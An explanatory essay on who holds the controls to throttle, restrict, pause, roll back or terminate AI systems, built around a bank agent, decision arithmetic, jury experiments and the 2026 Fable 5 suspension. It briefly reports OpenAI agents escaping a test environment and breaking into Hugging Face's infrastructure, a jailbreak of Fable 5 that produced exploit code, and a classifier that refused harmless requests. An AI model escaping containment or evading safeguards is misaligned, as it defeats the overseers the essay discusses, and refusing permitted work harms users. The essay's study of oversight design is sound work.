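# Who can throttle, restrict, pause or shut down an AI system: dividing authority over the controls

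## The controls, the people who might hold them, and the two kinds of error

People can slow down a running AI system, remove some of its functions, pause it or return it to an earlier version without shutting it down permanently. Different people may hold each of these powers, such as a customer using a chatbot, an engineer on night duty, the company that built the underlying model or a government department. Laws and contracts settle part of this division, and much of the rest depends on who can log in to the system.

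The question has become more urgent as companies deploy agents, AI systems that use software tools to run code, send messages or pay out money as well as answering questions. Lawmakers tend to picture a single switch. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 is titled the AI Kill Switch Act. The legal scholar Perez (2026) objects in *The Law of Stop* that this vocabulary makes stopping binary, a single act that turns a running machine off.

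### Five controls, from weakest to strongest

Throttling a system means reducing how fast or how much it works while leaving it running. OpenAI did this in late August 2026, when it restored a five-hour usage cap for ChatGPT Plus subscribers on its Work and Codex products, having removed it earlier that summer. Subscribers quoted in The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026) objected less to having limits than to being unable to predict them.

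Restricting means removing some users, tools, features or uses while the rest continues. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi met a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected the water and drove on at reduced speed. The same day, according to the chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo added limits on operating at times and in places with a raised risk of flooded fast roads. (NHTSA is the US road-safety regulator.)

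A pause halts all or part of a system but allows it to resume later. In July 2026, during an internal security test, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As part of its response, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported a second pause in September, which OpenAI promised to end only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

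Rolling back means returning to an earlier version of the model, its instructions or its settings. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a small example. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, added a line to the standing instructions of its programming tool Claude Code, telling the model to keep most final responses to 100 words. Wider tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line on 20 April.

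Terminating means ending a run, an agent or a deployment with no plan to resume it. In January 2026 the administration of New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, planned to terminate a city chatbot that had told businesses to break the law. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported that the administration had no date for taking it down.

The order is rough. A rollback that leaves a service running may disturb customers less than an hour's pause, but it ranks higher because it discards the newer version.

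The list is based on *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), which sorts twenty ways of limiting a deployed model into five categories: restrictions on users, limits on frequency of use, restrictions on capabilities or features, restrictions on use cases, and shutdown. Throttling corresponds to the frequency limits. Restricting covers the limits on users, features and uses. The shutdown category ranges from pulling a model off the market to destroying its data, so it includes both pauses and terminations. The paper mentions reverting to an earlier model only in passing.

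They also assume that the developer still hosts the model and that everyone else reaches it through an interface the developer controls. They leave out models that anyone can download, because a developer can do little to enforce a restriction on a copy running on someone else's machines.

### A bank's customer-service agent, and the scope of a control

An imaginary bank runs its customer-service agent on a model rented from a developer. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model in its own product. The agent handles 20,000 conversations a day, or about 14 a minute on average, and can issue refunds of up to $200 without approval. If it wrongly paid the maximum refund in one conversation out of a hundred, the bank would lose $40,000 a day. If it did so in every conversation, the bank would lose $4 million a day.

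The bank can set each control to a different scope, meaning the part of the system that the control affects.

| Control | Narrow scope | Broad scope |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | The agent works more slowly in one conversation | The agent takes half its usual traffic, and 10,000 customers a day wait or telephone |
| Restrict | One conversation loses the refund tool | No conversation can issue a refund |
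| Pause | One conversation freezes until an employee has read it | Every conversation freezes |
| Roll back | Mortgage enquiries return to last week's instructions | The whole service returns to last week's instructions |
| Terminate | One conversation ends and an employee takes over | The bank withdraws the agent |

Ending one conversation is the strongest control at the smallest scope and inconveniences one person, while halving the agent's traffic is the weakest control but affects thousands of people. So a rule such as "junior staff may throttle but only executives may terminate" gets the bank's risks backwards unless it also states a scope. A control's granularity is how finely its strength and scope can vary.

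Real systems offer some of this choice. Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026), a software vendor's guide, explains that Anthropic's business customers can cap spending for a whole organisation or for one workspace inside it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused only those runs of its most advanced models in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then examined each workload separately before letting it resume. Waymo suspended its robotaxis in a single city after the flood (TTNews, 2026).

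The opposite happened on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, as Perez explains, so the only available control that satisfied this restriction on some users was a pause for everyone, and the company disabled both models.

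### Who might hold a control, and what each can see

Anyone who might hold the controls sees only part of what is happening. In early March 2026, users began complaining that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic could not at first reproduce the problem in its own use or its tests. The users could not have found the cause, because three unrelated changes had each affected a different group of them on a different schedule. Even engineers with access to the code took more than a week to confirm one of the three.

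People further from the system can take a broader view, but they take longer to act. Waymo limited its cars on the day of the flood, and its Safety Board reviewed the matter and decided on a recall four days later. In a separate case about freeway construction zones, the board met on 1 June, asked for more information and decided on 8 June, according to a recall report published by NHTSA (2026). Regulators are further away still, though they may know things that companies do not. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complains that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow way around the safeguards. Anthropic, meanwhile, was keeping 30 days of customer data to study such attacks.

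In the bank, the positions look roughly like this:

| Who | What they can see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| User (a customer) | Their own conversation, and whether the answer fits their case | Whether others have the same trouble |
| Front-line operator (call-centre staff) | The conversations passed to them, with the customer's account | The cause, and the total number affected |
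| On-call engineer | Logs, error rates, recent changes to the software | Whether a given refund was owed |
| Safety or risk officer | Patterns across incidents and complaints, legal duties | The state of the system minute by minute |
| Product owner | Usage, costs, what else depends on the agent | Harm that does not show up in those figures |
| Executive or board | The cost of a stop to the whole bank | Technical detail, and most events until someone reports them |
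| Developer, as supplier | The model's behaviour across many customers, and coming changes to it | The bank's accounts and refund policy |
| Regulator | Reports and complaints from many banks | Live data, unless it asks |

Some people are well placed to hold strong controls with a narrow scope because they are close to the system in use. CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, lets the end user or operator switch off the AI component, override a decision, or reverse it afterwards. One of its examples is a self-driving minibus run by the Chinese company Baidu, where a staff member on board can take over by braking and doesn't need a view of the whole fleet to do so.

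### Ability, formal authority and real authority

The person listed on an organisation chart as able to stop the agent may lack the power to do so in practice. Technical ability means that a working mechanism exists, such as a command that disables refunds and that the agent obeys. Formal authority is the recognised right to decide whether to use the mechanism. Real authority is the practical power to make that decision, which requires information, access to the mechanism and enough standing for others to accept what is done.

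The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, drew the distinction between the last two and built a model of it. A superior has the right to choose a project. She learns enough to choose for herself with probability *E*, and her subordinate learns enough with probability *e*. If she is informed, she decides. If only he is informed, she approves what he recommends, because overruling him blindly would probably make things worse. Her expected gain is

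*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*),

where *B* is the value to her of her favourite project, *α* is the fraction of that value she can expect when he picks, and *g*(*E*) is the cost of informing herself. The subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Overload and urgency both enlarge it, since they leave the superior less time to learn.

Aghion and Tirole had ordinary business projects in mind, but their arithmetic also applies to the bank. Suppose the risk officer has the sole right to stop the agent and understands a given incident in time in 10% of cases, while the on-call engineer does in 80%. The officer then decides in 10% of cases, and the engineer effectively decides in 80% of the rest, which is 72% of all cases. In the remaining 18%, neither knows enough. In the model, people who lack information prefer doing nothing to choosing at random, so neither acts, whether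 or not the hazard is real.

Whoever holds a control needs authority as well as information. Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, point out that banks mostly rent their AI, and that a named owner inside the bank has no real authority if the supplier's contract never granted it. (Both work for a firm that sells compliance products to banks.) Standing matters too, even for a machine as simple as an escalator. Perez recounts the death of a man who fell on an escalator at a Massachusetts station in February 2026 and whose shirt tightened around his throat. The stop button was marked and worked, and anyone was entitled to press it, but riders passed by for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee pressed it.

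### Too much and too little

The two basic errors in deciding whether to stop an AI system are stopping it when there is no serious hazard (a false stop) and failing to stop it when there is one (a missed stop). O'Brien and colleagues note that designers of monitoring systems have to limit both false alarms and missed alarms, and in practice a more sensitive alarm usually produces more false alarms and fewer missed ones.

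Most decisions about the bank's agent fall between stopping it and letting it carry on, so two broader terms are useful. Blunt action is stronger or broader than the problem calls for, such as withdrawing the agent from every customer because one branch's refunds look odd. Lax action is weaker, narrower or later than the problem calls for, and includes doing nothing. A justified stop can still be blunt. The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was blunt because it cut off more people than the government said it wanted to exclude. Whether it was also a false stop remains in dispute, because Anthropic held that the method shown to it exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

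New York City was too lax with its chatbot. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) found that the city was still running it in April 2024, despite widespread evidence that it gave bad advice. The plan to end it came almost 22 months later.

Missed stops leave more of a record than false stops. Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently code some 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. He retained 1,213 of them and found no stop in about 80%. That figure doesn't show which error is more common, because a database of harms is unlikely to include systems that someone shut down needlessly or stopped before they hurt anybody.

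### Three explanations

People may act too broadly or too little because the controls they hold do not fit the decisions they face. At the bank, for example, an engineer who sees forty suspicious refunds and can only turn off the whole agent has to choose between cutting off 20,000 conversations a day and letting the refunds continue. Both choices are wrong, and a switch that disabled only refunds would remove the dilemma. O'Brien and colleagues recommended a range of targeted corrections partly to make developers more willing to act as a precaution, but they did not test whether it would have that effect.

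Unclear authority is a rival explanation, and surveys give it some support. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people for its *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). It found that 56% did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting one down. Only 12% had a process that was both documented and regularly tested, according to ISACA's *The AI security gap*. Engineers may have a procedure that an auditor doesn't know about, but the auditor's ignorance is still a bad sign. Perez's coding also supports this explanation for some harms. Where a stop was possible but absent, informational, economic and societal cases mostly lacked clear legal authority, while physical and agentic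 cases mostly lacked the technical means.

The other rival is bad incentives. Whoever stops a system loses money and reputation at once, while the harm prevented may never become visible. O'Brien and colleagues add that competitors can gain from a cautious company's shutdown, and that the losses grow as customers depend more on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either. According to The Markup, a partner at the firm that helped build New York City's chatbot told a panel that officials always asked "How do we get to yes?", and that concerns were to be worked through but "not as a means to slow things down".

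The explanations predict different things. If coarse controls are to blame, the bank's engineer will behave better once refunds have their own switch, even with the same boss and bonus. If authority is to blame, naming one person to decide should help even when the only control is an off switch. If incentives are to blame, neither change will do much. The June order fits the first explanation well, since Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep its American customers connected and no way to do so. The New York chatbot fits it badly, because the city left the chatbot on even though switching it off would have been roughly proportionate to the problem.

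## Choosing how many settings to provide, and what happens when there are too few

A system that can do serious harm needs at least one setting between leaving it alone and stopping it, usually a switch that disables the function most likely to do the damage. This advice rests on simple arithmetic, but there is less evidence about how people behave. Experiments on juries and on forecasting support it, but nobody seems to have tested it by giving one group coarse controls over an AI system and another group fine ones. Extra settings also have drawbacks, some of which make a needed stop less likely.

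### Where a middle setting changes the best decision

An alert at the bank suggests that the customer-service agent has a flaw. If the flaw is real and nobody acts, it will cost the bank $1,000,000. Stopping the agent costs $200,000 in lost service and prevents the whole loss. Disabling refunds costs $30,000 and prevents 70% of it, since some of the damage comes from wrong advice. The engineer on call has to act before anyone can confirm the flaw, and puts the probability that it is real at *p*. The expected costs are:

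- doing nothing: 1,000,000*p*
- disabling refunds: 30,000 + 300,000*p*, because 30% of the loss still gets through
- stopping the agent: 200,000

An engineer who can only leave the agent alone or stop it should stop it when 1,000,000*p* exceeds 200,000, which means when *p* is above 20%. The refund switch adds two comparisons. Disabling refunds beats doing nothing when

30,000 + 300,000*p* < 1,000,000*p*,

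so when *p* is above 30,000/700,000, or about 4.3%. Stopping beats disabling refunds when

200,000 < 30,000 + 300,000*p*,

so when *p* is above 170,000/300,000, or about 56.7%.

| Chance that the flaw is real | Do nothing | Disable refunds | Stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20,000 | $36,000 | $200,000 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $60,000 | $200,000 |
| 20% | $200,000 | $90,000 | $200,000 |
| 40% | $400,000 | $150,000 | $200,000 |
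| 70% | $700,000 | $240,000 | $200,000 |

Without the refund switch, even an engineer who reasons perfectly will be too lax when the chance is between 4.3% and 20%, and too blunt when it is between 20% and 56.7%. The loss is greatest at 20%, where both available choices cost $200,000 and disabling refunds would have cost $90,000. The engineer's behaviour will also look erratic, because a small change in the evidence, from 19% to 21%, takes the bank from letting the agent pay refunds to cutting off 20,000 conversations a day.

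The same reasoning works for other figures. Let *H* be the harm if nobody acts, *S* the cost of a stop that prevents all of it, *R* the cost of a restriction, and *f* the fraction of the harm that the restriction prevents. Restricting beats doing nothing when *p* > *R*/(*fH*), and stopping beats restricting when *p* > (*S* − *R*)/((1 − *f*)*H*). Restricting is the best choice between those thresholds, a range that exists only if *R* < *fS*. A restriction that prevents 70% of the harm must therefore cost less than 70% as much as a full stop, which at the bank is $140,000. If disabling refunds cost $150,000, it would not be the best choice at any probability.

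The refund switch alone can save up to $110,000, but further settings tend to add less. Suppose the bank could also cap refunds at $50, which costs $10,000 and prevents 40% of the harm. The cap would be the best choice at probabilities between 2.5% and about 6.7%, and would save at most about $7,100. A setting stronger than the refund switch would be more useful. If handing every conversation about money to staff cost $110,000 and prevented 90% of the harm, it would be the best choice between 40% and 90% and would save up to about $33,000.

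This assumes that the engineer cares equally about both kinds of loss, which is doubtful given the incentives against stopping. With only two settings, an engineer who feels the full cost of any interruption but only half of the harm from a flaw will not stop the agent until the chance of a real flaw passes 40%. At 30%, the engineer does nothing, and the bank's expected loss is $300,000. If the same engineer has a refund switch, they will use it at 30%, as an unbiased engineer would, and the expected loss falls to $120,000. Coarse controls and bad incentives can each explain inaction, and they can also make each other worse.

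### Mock jurors without a middle verdict

The closest experimental evidence comes from a study of jury verdicts prompted by a murder trial. During the 1967 Detroit riots, Ronald August, a white policeman, shot Auburey Pollard, a Black 19-year-old, at the Algiers Motel. The judge told the jury to choose between first-degree murder and acquittal, and it acquitted August. Many lawyers believed it did so because it had no intermediate verdicts to choose from. The social psychologist Neil Vidmar tested that idea by giving mock jurors a similar shooting case with deliberately ambiguous evidence.

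Kaplan and Simon (1972), in *Latitude and Severity of Sentencing Options, Race of the Victim*, report Vidmar's results with mock jurors. When the jurors could choose only between innocence and first-degree murder, 54% acquitted and 46% convicted. When they could also choose second-degree murder or manslaughter, 8% acquitted and 8% convicted of first-degree murder, which leaves about 84% who chose a verdict in between. Given the same evidence, removing the middle verdicts moved people to both extremes, as the bank calculation would predict.

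Kaplan and Simon then ran their own version with 307 white undergraduates and a less lurid crime, in which a driver had killed a pedestrian. They varied the strength of the evidence, the available verdicts and the victim's race, though race made little difference. When the only guilty verdict was first-degree murder, with a penalty of 25 years to life, about 76% of jurors acquitted. When it was manslaughter, with one to five years, 45% to 55% acquitted, depending on the victim's race. With all the verdicts available, 43% to 45% acquitted, and one juror out of 71 convicted of first-degree murder, compared with about a quarter when that was the only guilty verdict.

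Offering all the verdicts did not significantly reduce acquittals compared with offering manslaughter alone. The number of options seems to have mattered less than whether one of them was mild enough. This gives the bank a reason to build one mild restriction before building a graduated set of five.

The effect also depended on how strong the evidence was. When it was strong, 9 of the 21 jurors who could convict only of first-degree murder acquitted, compared with 1 of the 15 who could choose from every verdict. When it was weak, nearly everyone acquitted, including all 18 jurors with the restricted choice and 13 of the 15 with the full choice. The groups are small, but the pattern is plausible, because a middle option matters most to people who think something must be done but find the only available response too harsh.

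People also seem to demand more proof before they impose a heavier penalty. Lundrigan, Dhami and Mueller-Johnson (2018) describe an experiment by Martin and Schum in which mock jurors raised their standard for "beyond reasonable doubt" when the charge was murder. The bank's engineer rationally does something similar, requiring a 20% chance before stopping the agent but only a 4.3% chance before disabling refunds.

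A later experiment in which people deliberated in groups gave a less clear result. *Effects of Reasonable Doubt Definition and Inclusion of a Lesser Charge* (Koch and Devine, 1999) had 49 mock juries of four to seven students read an edited transcript of a real murder trial and reach unanimous verdicts. Juries with a lesser charge available convicted more often overall, but only when the instructions didn't define "reasonable doubt". When the instructions defined the standard of proof as being "firmly convinced" of guilt, the lesser charge didn't have this effect, and more juries convicted of murder. A clear statement of how sure people need to be may partly substitute for a middle option.

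These experiments support the claim that a missing option can push people towards both extremes, but they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be for someone controlling an AI system. Jurors decide what a person deserves, and may acquit a careless driver because life imprisonment would be unjust, whereas an engineer doesn't have to be fair to a refund tool. The mock jurors were students with nothing at stake and no time pressure, and they chose only once. An engineer can disable refunds now and stop the agent an hour later, which makes a middle setting more valuable than a middle verdict, though it also gives the engineer an excuse to put off the stop. The experiments also left out the pressure that colleagues and bosses put on whoever halts the work, and studies of stop-work authority in industry are a better guide to that.

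### Forecasters who could adjust the algorithm a little

Other research examines people who reject a useful system because they cannot correct it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how 20 high-school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Participants could rely on a statistical model or their own judgement, and they earned more money for more accurate forecasts. The experimenters told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

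In the first study, which 288 people completed, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% chose it, and when they could move every forecast by up to 10 points, 76% chose it. Both of these groups also made smaller errors on average than people who could change nothing, because more of them used the model.

A second study, with 816 people recruited online, varied how far they could move each forecast. When no adjustment was allowed, 47% chose the model. The share was 71% with a limit of 10 points, 71% with 5 points and 68% with 2 points, and these three figures do not differ significantly. Most people did not use the full adjustment they were allowed. Those who could move a forecast by 10 points moved it by 5 on average, and those allowed 2 points moved it by 1.3.

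In a third study, Dietvorst and colleagues added a round of forecasts before the choice, so that people would know how the process had gone. Those who had been free to modify the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process, and more likely to choose the model again, than those who had not.

Refusing to use the model at all is a blunt action, and giving people a small amount of control made refusal less common. The result applies best to users and front-line staff who are deciding whether to keep working with an AI system. If call-centre employees can correct one refund, they may be less inclined to demand that the bank withdraw the agent. The result is a poor guide to how an engineer would act in a possible disaster, because nobody in the experiments had to prevent harm and the most anyone could lose was a bonus of a few dollars.

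In the second study, people were about as willing to rely on the model with a limit of 2 points as with a limit of 10, so their willingness was a poor guide to how much control they had. If a bank asked its staff whether they felt in control, it might get the same answers about a switch that disables refunds and a switch that barely reduces them. The bank has to measure how much harm a setting prevents to find out whether it works.

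### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic faced a large version of the bank's problem in June 2026. On 9 June it had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, so that it identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

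The government tried a milder course first. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official added that the models had to stay locked down until the government hardened its own security, which might take a few weeks.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 12 June required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. His stated reason, according to a copy of the letter seen by Reuters (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026), was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and that night it switched both models off for everyone and left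 its other models running.

The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to build a nationality check. Asking users their nationality at login would not have been enough. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for affected businesses, points out that customers also reach the models through internal tools, autonomous agents and other software that forwards prompts automatically. An American company's foreign employees might be using any of these without Anthropic's knowledge.

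Anthropic disputed both the need for the order and its breadth. It argued that one narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every developer would halt all new releases. When it later tested the exploit demonstration, every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same code. The company still accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process grounded in law and technical facts.

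Outside opinion was divided. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, according to Reuters. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, who could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought the company was to blame for the order because it had described its product as a munition.

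The models came back in stages. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that a second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The letter did not exempt Fable 5, so Mythos 5 returned first despite having fewer safeguards, probably because it had few users and Anthropic already knew who they were. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day, 19 days after the suspension. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), the company had agreed to look for security risks and address them, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option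 of reimposing the controls.

Anthropic had meanwhile built a setting that fitted the problem better. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and responses, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and Fable 5 passes any blocked request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. This control restricts what the model will do, whatever the user's nationality. By contrast, the order imposed its licence requirement on the two models themselves and did not refer to particular outputs, as an essay in the Harvard Law Review notes.

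The new setting also stopped some harmless uses, though on a much smaller scale. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users were complaining that the model refused basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks more than before. Still, programmers lose much less when a request goes to an older model than when the model they use is completely unavailable.

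Anthropic's side of the dispute is good evidence that a missing control can force a blunt action. It is less clear that the government issued a broad order because it lacked a narrower tool. Mayer Brown says the Commerce Department used the tools it had, directives and negotiations, and could later adopt more tailored controls, such as a published technical threshold for models of concern. But the administration had been in open conflict with Anthropic since February, and officials may have wanted a broad order, in which case a more precise legal tool would not have helped.

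The government soon used a narrower approach with another company, OpenAI. Sobhan reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. That restriction was easy to carry out because OpenAI was deciding who to give access to and didn't have to take it away from anyone.

### Cruise and California's graded restrictions

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that companies need to run driverless cars in the state. Its former rule, *Suspension or Revocation of Permit* in the California Code of Regulations, covered only suspending or revoking a permit. The DMV seldom did either, and had acted against only two companies according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

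One was Pony.ai, whose test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. The DMV quickly took away its permit. Federal investigators later traced the crash to a rare software error affecting three vehicles. They concluded that the company's fix was sufficient and the cars did not need to leave the road permanently. Pony.ai had its permit back by late 2022, on the condition that a safety driver was in the car.

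The other was Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In August 2023, days after another state agency let Cruise expand its commercial service to all hours, its cars blocked emergency responders, froze at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV did not want to take all of Cruise's cars off the road, but it had no formal power to impose a milder restriction. It negotiated with Cruise, which voluntarily cut its fleet by half.

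This was a reasonable way around a coarse rule, but it required Cruise's consent. If Cruise had refused, the DMV would have had to suspend the permit or back down. A regulator with only those two options has a weak bargaining position whenever the company knows that a full suspension would look excessive.

Halving the fleet did not prevent a serious accident. On the evening of 2 October 2023 a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) describes what followed. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. At a meeting the next day Cruise showed officials video that ended at the first stop, and did not mention the second movement. The DMV learned of that movement from another government agency and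 received the full footage on 13 October.

On 24 October 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, on the main grounds that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could continue testing with a safety driver because that required a separate permit, according to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Dividing permission among several permits had given the regulator a middle setting that the rule on suspensions did not provide. Cruise never regained its driverless permits, and General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi service.

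The lack of graded powers can't be blamed for the October accident. A binding restriction in August would probably have looked much like the voluntary one, and the August incidents gave little warning that a car might drag someone. In October the DMV had strong reasons for a suspension, including the missing footage, and having more options would not have changed them. But the old rule did mean that the DMV needed the company's consent to take a moderate step.

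The DMV has since written the middle settings into its rules. On 28 April 2026 it adopted regulations that let it impose targeted restrictions, including limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some provisions took effect immediately, and others were to follow over the next few months. According to the California State Assembly paper, the DMV can also shorten operating hours and require a person in the vehicle, and the new powers mirror the voluntary measures Cruise took in 2023.

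The rules also let local emergency officials declare a temporary exclusion zone, and a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the officials' message. A fire chief can now clear one street of these cars without asking anyone to suspend a permit for the whole state.

The DMV also needed better information before it could use finer settings. It had learned of cars stranded in traffic only through social media and the news. Companies must now report each such stop, including how long it lasted, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several cars failed at once. Without those details, the DMV could hardly tell whether a problem called for fewer cars, different streets or a full suspension.

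### What extra settings cost

Choosing between settings takes time. At the bank's worst rate, with the agent wrongly paying $200 in every conversation, an hour's delay costs about $167,000 if the flaw is real. If there is a 20% chance that it is, the expected cost of an hour's delay is at most about $33,000. That is well below the $110,000 that the refund switch can save, so the bank can take some time to choose. The Cruise car, however, dragged the pedestrian 20 feet within seconds, and a person with so little time to act needs one obvious control.

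Building a setting during an emergency takes much longer than choosing one. Anthropic spent much of the suspension reviewing the evidence with the government and its partners and training the new classifier, and nobody could use Fable 5 in the meantime. A fine control can prevent a blunt action only if it already exists when the alert arrives, so an organisation has to guess in advance which functions, customers or places it may need to separate. It will sometimes guess wrong. Anthropic could control access by model and by type of request, but the order restricted access by nationality.

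More settings also create more ways to misunderstand what is switched off. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to check model names, aliases, routing rules and fallback behaviour, because software might still be sending requests to a suspended model under another name. Similarly, the bank's dashboard could show refunds as disabled while the agent keeps giving away money by issuing goodwill credits through a different tool.

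The people holding the controls then need a way to decide how serious a problem is, because extra settings are of limited use if two parties cannot agree whether a problem is minor. Anthropic argued that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. After the June order, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting a way to rate the severity of bypasses of AI safeguards. Their proposal scores a bypass on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it and how easily someone could find it.

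The most serious drawback is that a middle setting can become a way of avoiding a necessary stop. Kaplan and Simon worried that jurors' natural caution might similarly lead them to give some guilty people less than they deserved and to convict some innocent people of a minor offence. Vidmar's figures could be read the same way. The middle verdicts cut acquittals from 54% to 8%, but they also cut first-degree convictions from 46% to 8%. If the defendant really had committed first-degree murder, most of that second drop was a mistake.

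At the bank, disabling refunds when the flaw is certain costs $330,000, compared with $200,000 for stopping the agent. The $130,000 difference is larger than the most the bank can lose by not having the refund switch. With the switch available, the biased engineer, who feels only half of the harm, would never stop the agent, even when sure that the flaw was real. Half of the remaining harm plus the $30,000 feels like $180,000 to the engineer, which is less than the $200,000 for a stop.

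Suppose every probability from 0 to 100% is equally likely. An engineer who has only two settings and uses them perfectly costs the bank an average of $180,000 per alert. Adding a middle setting, which disables refunds, lowers that to about $151,000 if the engineer uses all three perfectly. But an engineer who disables refunds every time, whatever the evidence, brings the average back to $180,000, so the bank gains nothing from having added the middle setting.

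Defining the standard may partly solve this problem, since the juries in Koch and Devine's study that had a defined standard of proof were more willing to convict of murder. The bank could post its own standard next to the refund switch, so that the engineer knows to stop the whole agent once the chance of a real flaw passes 57%.

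## Designing a stop that can be used without hesitation

A posted threshold helps an engineer who has a few minutes to think, but someone watching money leave the bank every second needs a control that they can use without working anything out. Factories have had one for decades, the red button on a yellow background. ISO 13850, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets out its design principles. The current edition, *Safety of machinery* (2015), defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action sets off to avert or reduce a hazard to people, machinery or work in progress. Most of the standard's rules also apply to a software agent, once the bank has decided what counts as the agent's power supply.

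### One action that always works

On a factory floor the single action is usually pushing a button or pulling a rope beside a conveyor. For the bank's agent it should be one click on a page that staff already have open, with no password to look up and no form asking for a reason. There should be no "Are you sure?" box either. The European Commission's guide to the EU's machinery rules suggests this kind of confirmation for ordinary commands on computer-controlled machines, but it would add a second action to an emergency stop. Factories prevent accidental presses with a collar around the button, but according to the European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices* (2014), a full collar is in principle unacceptable because people must be able to reach the button quickly.

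The stop must also be available at all times and override every other function. The Commission applied this strictly to the "flap stop", a hinged cover with a red button, used mostly on small machines such as bench drills. Pushing the button makes the flap press the real stop switch underneath. The Commission does not accept this device as an emergency stop because it doesn't work if someone leaves the flap open. A stop button for the bank's agent would fail the same test if it ran on the agent's servers or used the same login service, because one fault could disable both.

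No start command may take effect on the stopped operations until someone resets the stop. This matters even more in software, because many servers run a supervisor program that relaunches programs that end unexpectedly. If the engineer kills the agent, the supervisor may restart it within seconds, as it would after a crash, so the stop has to apply to the supervisor too.

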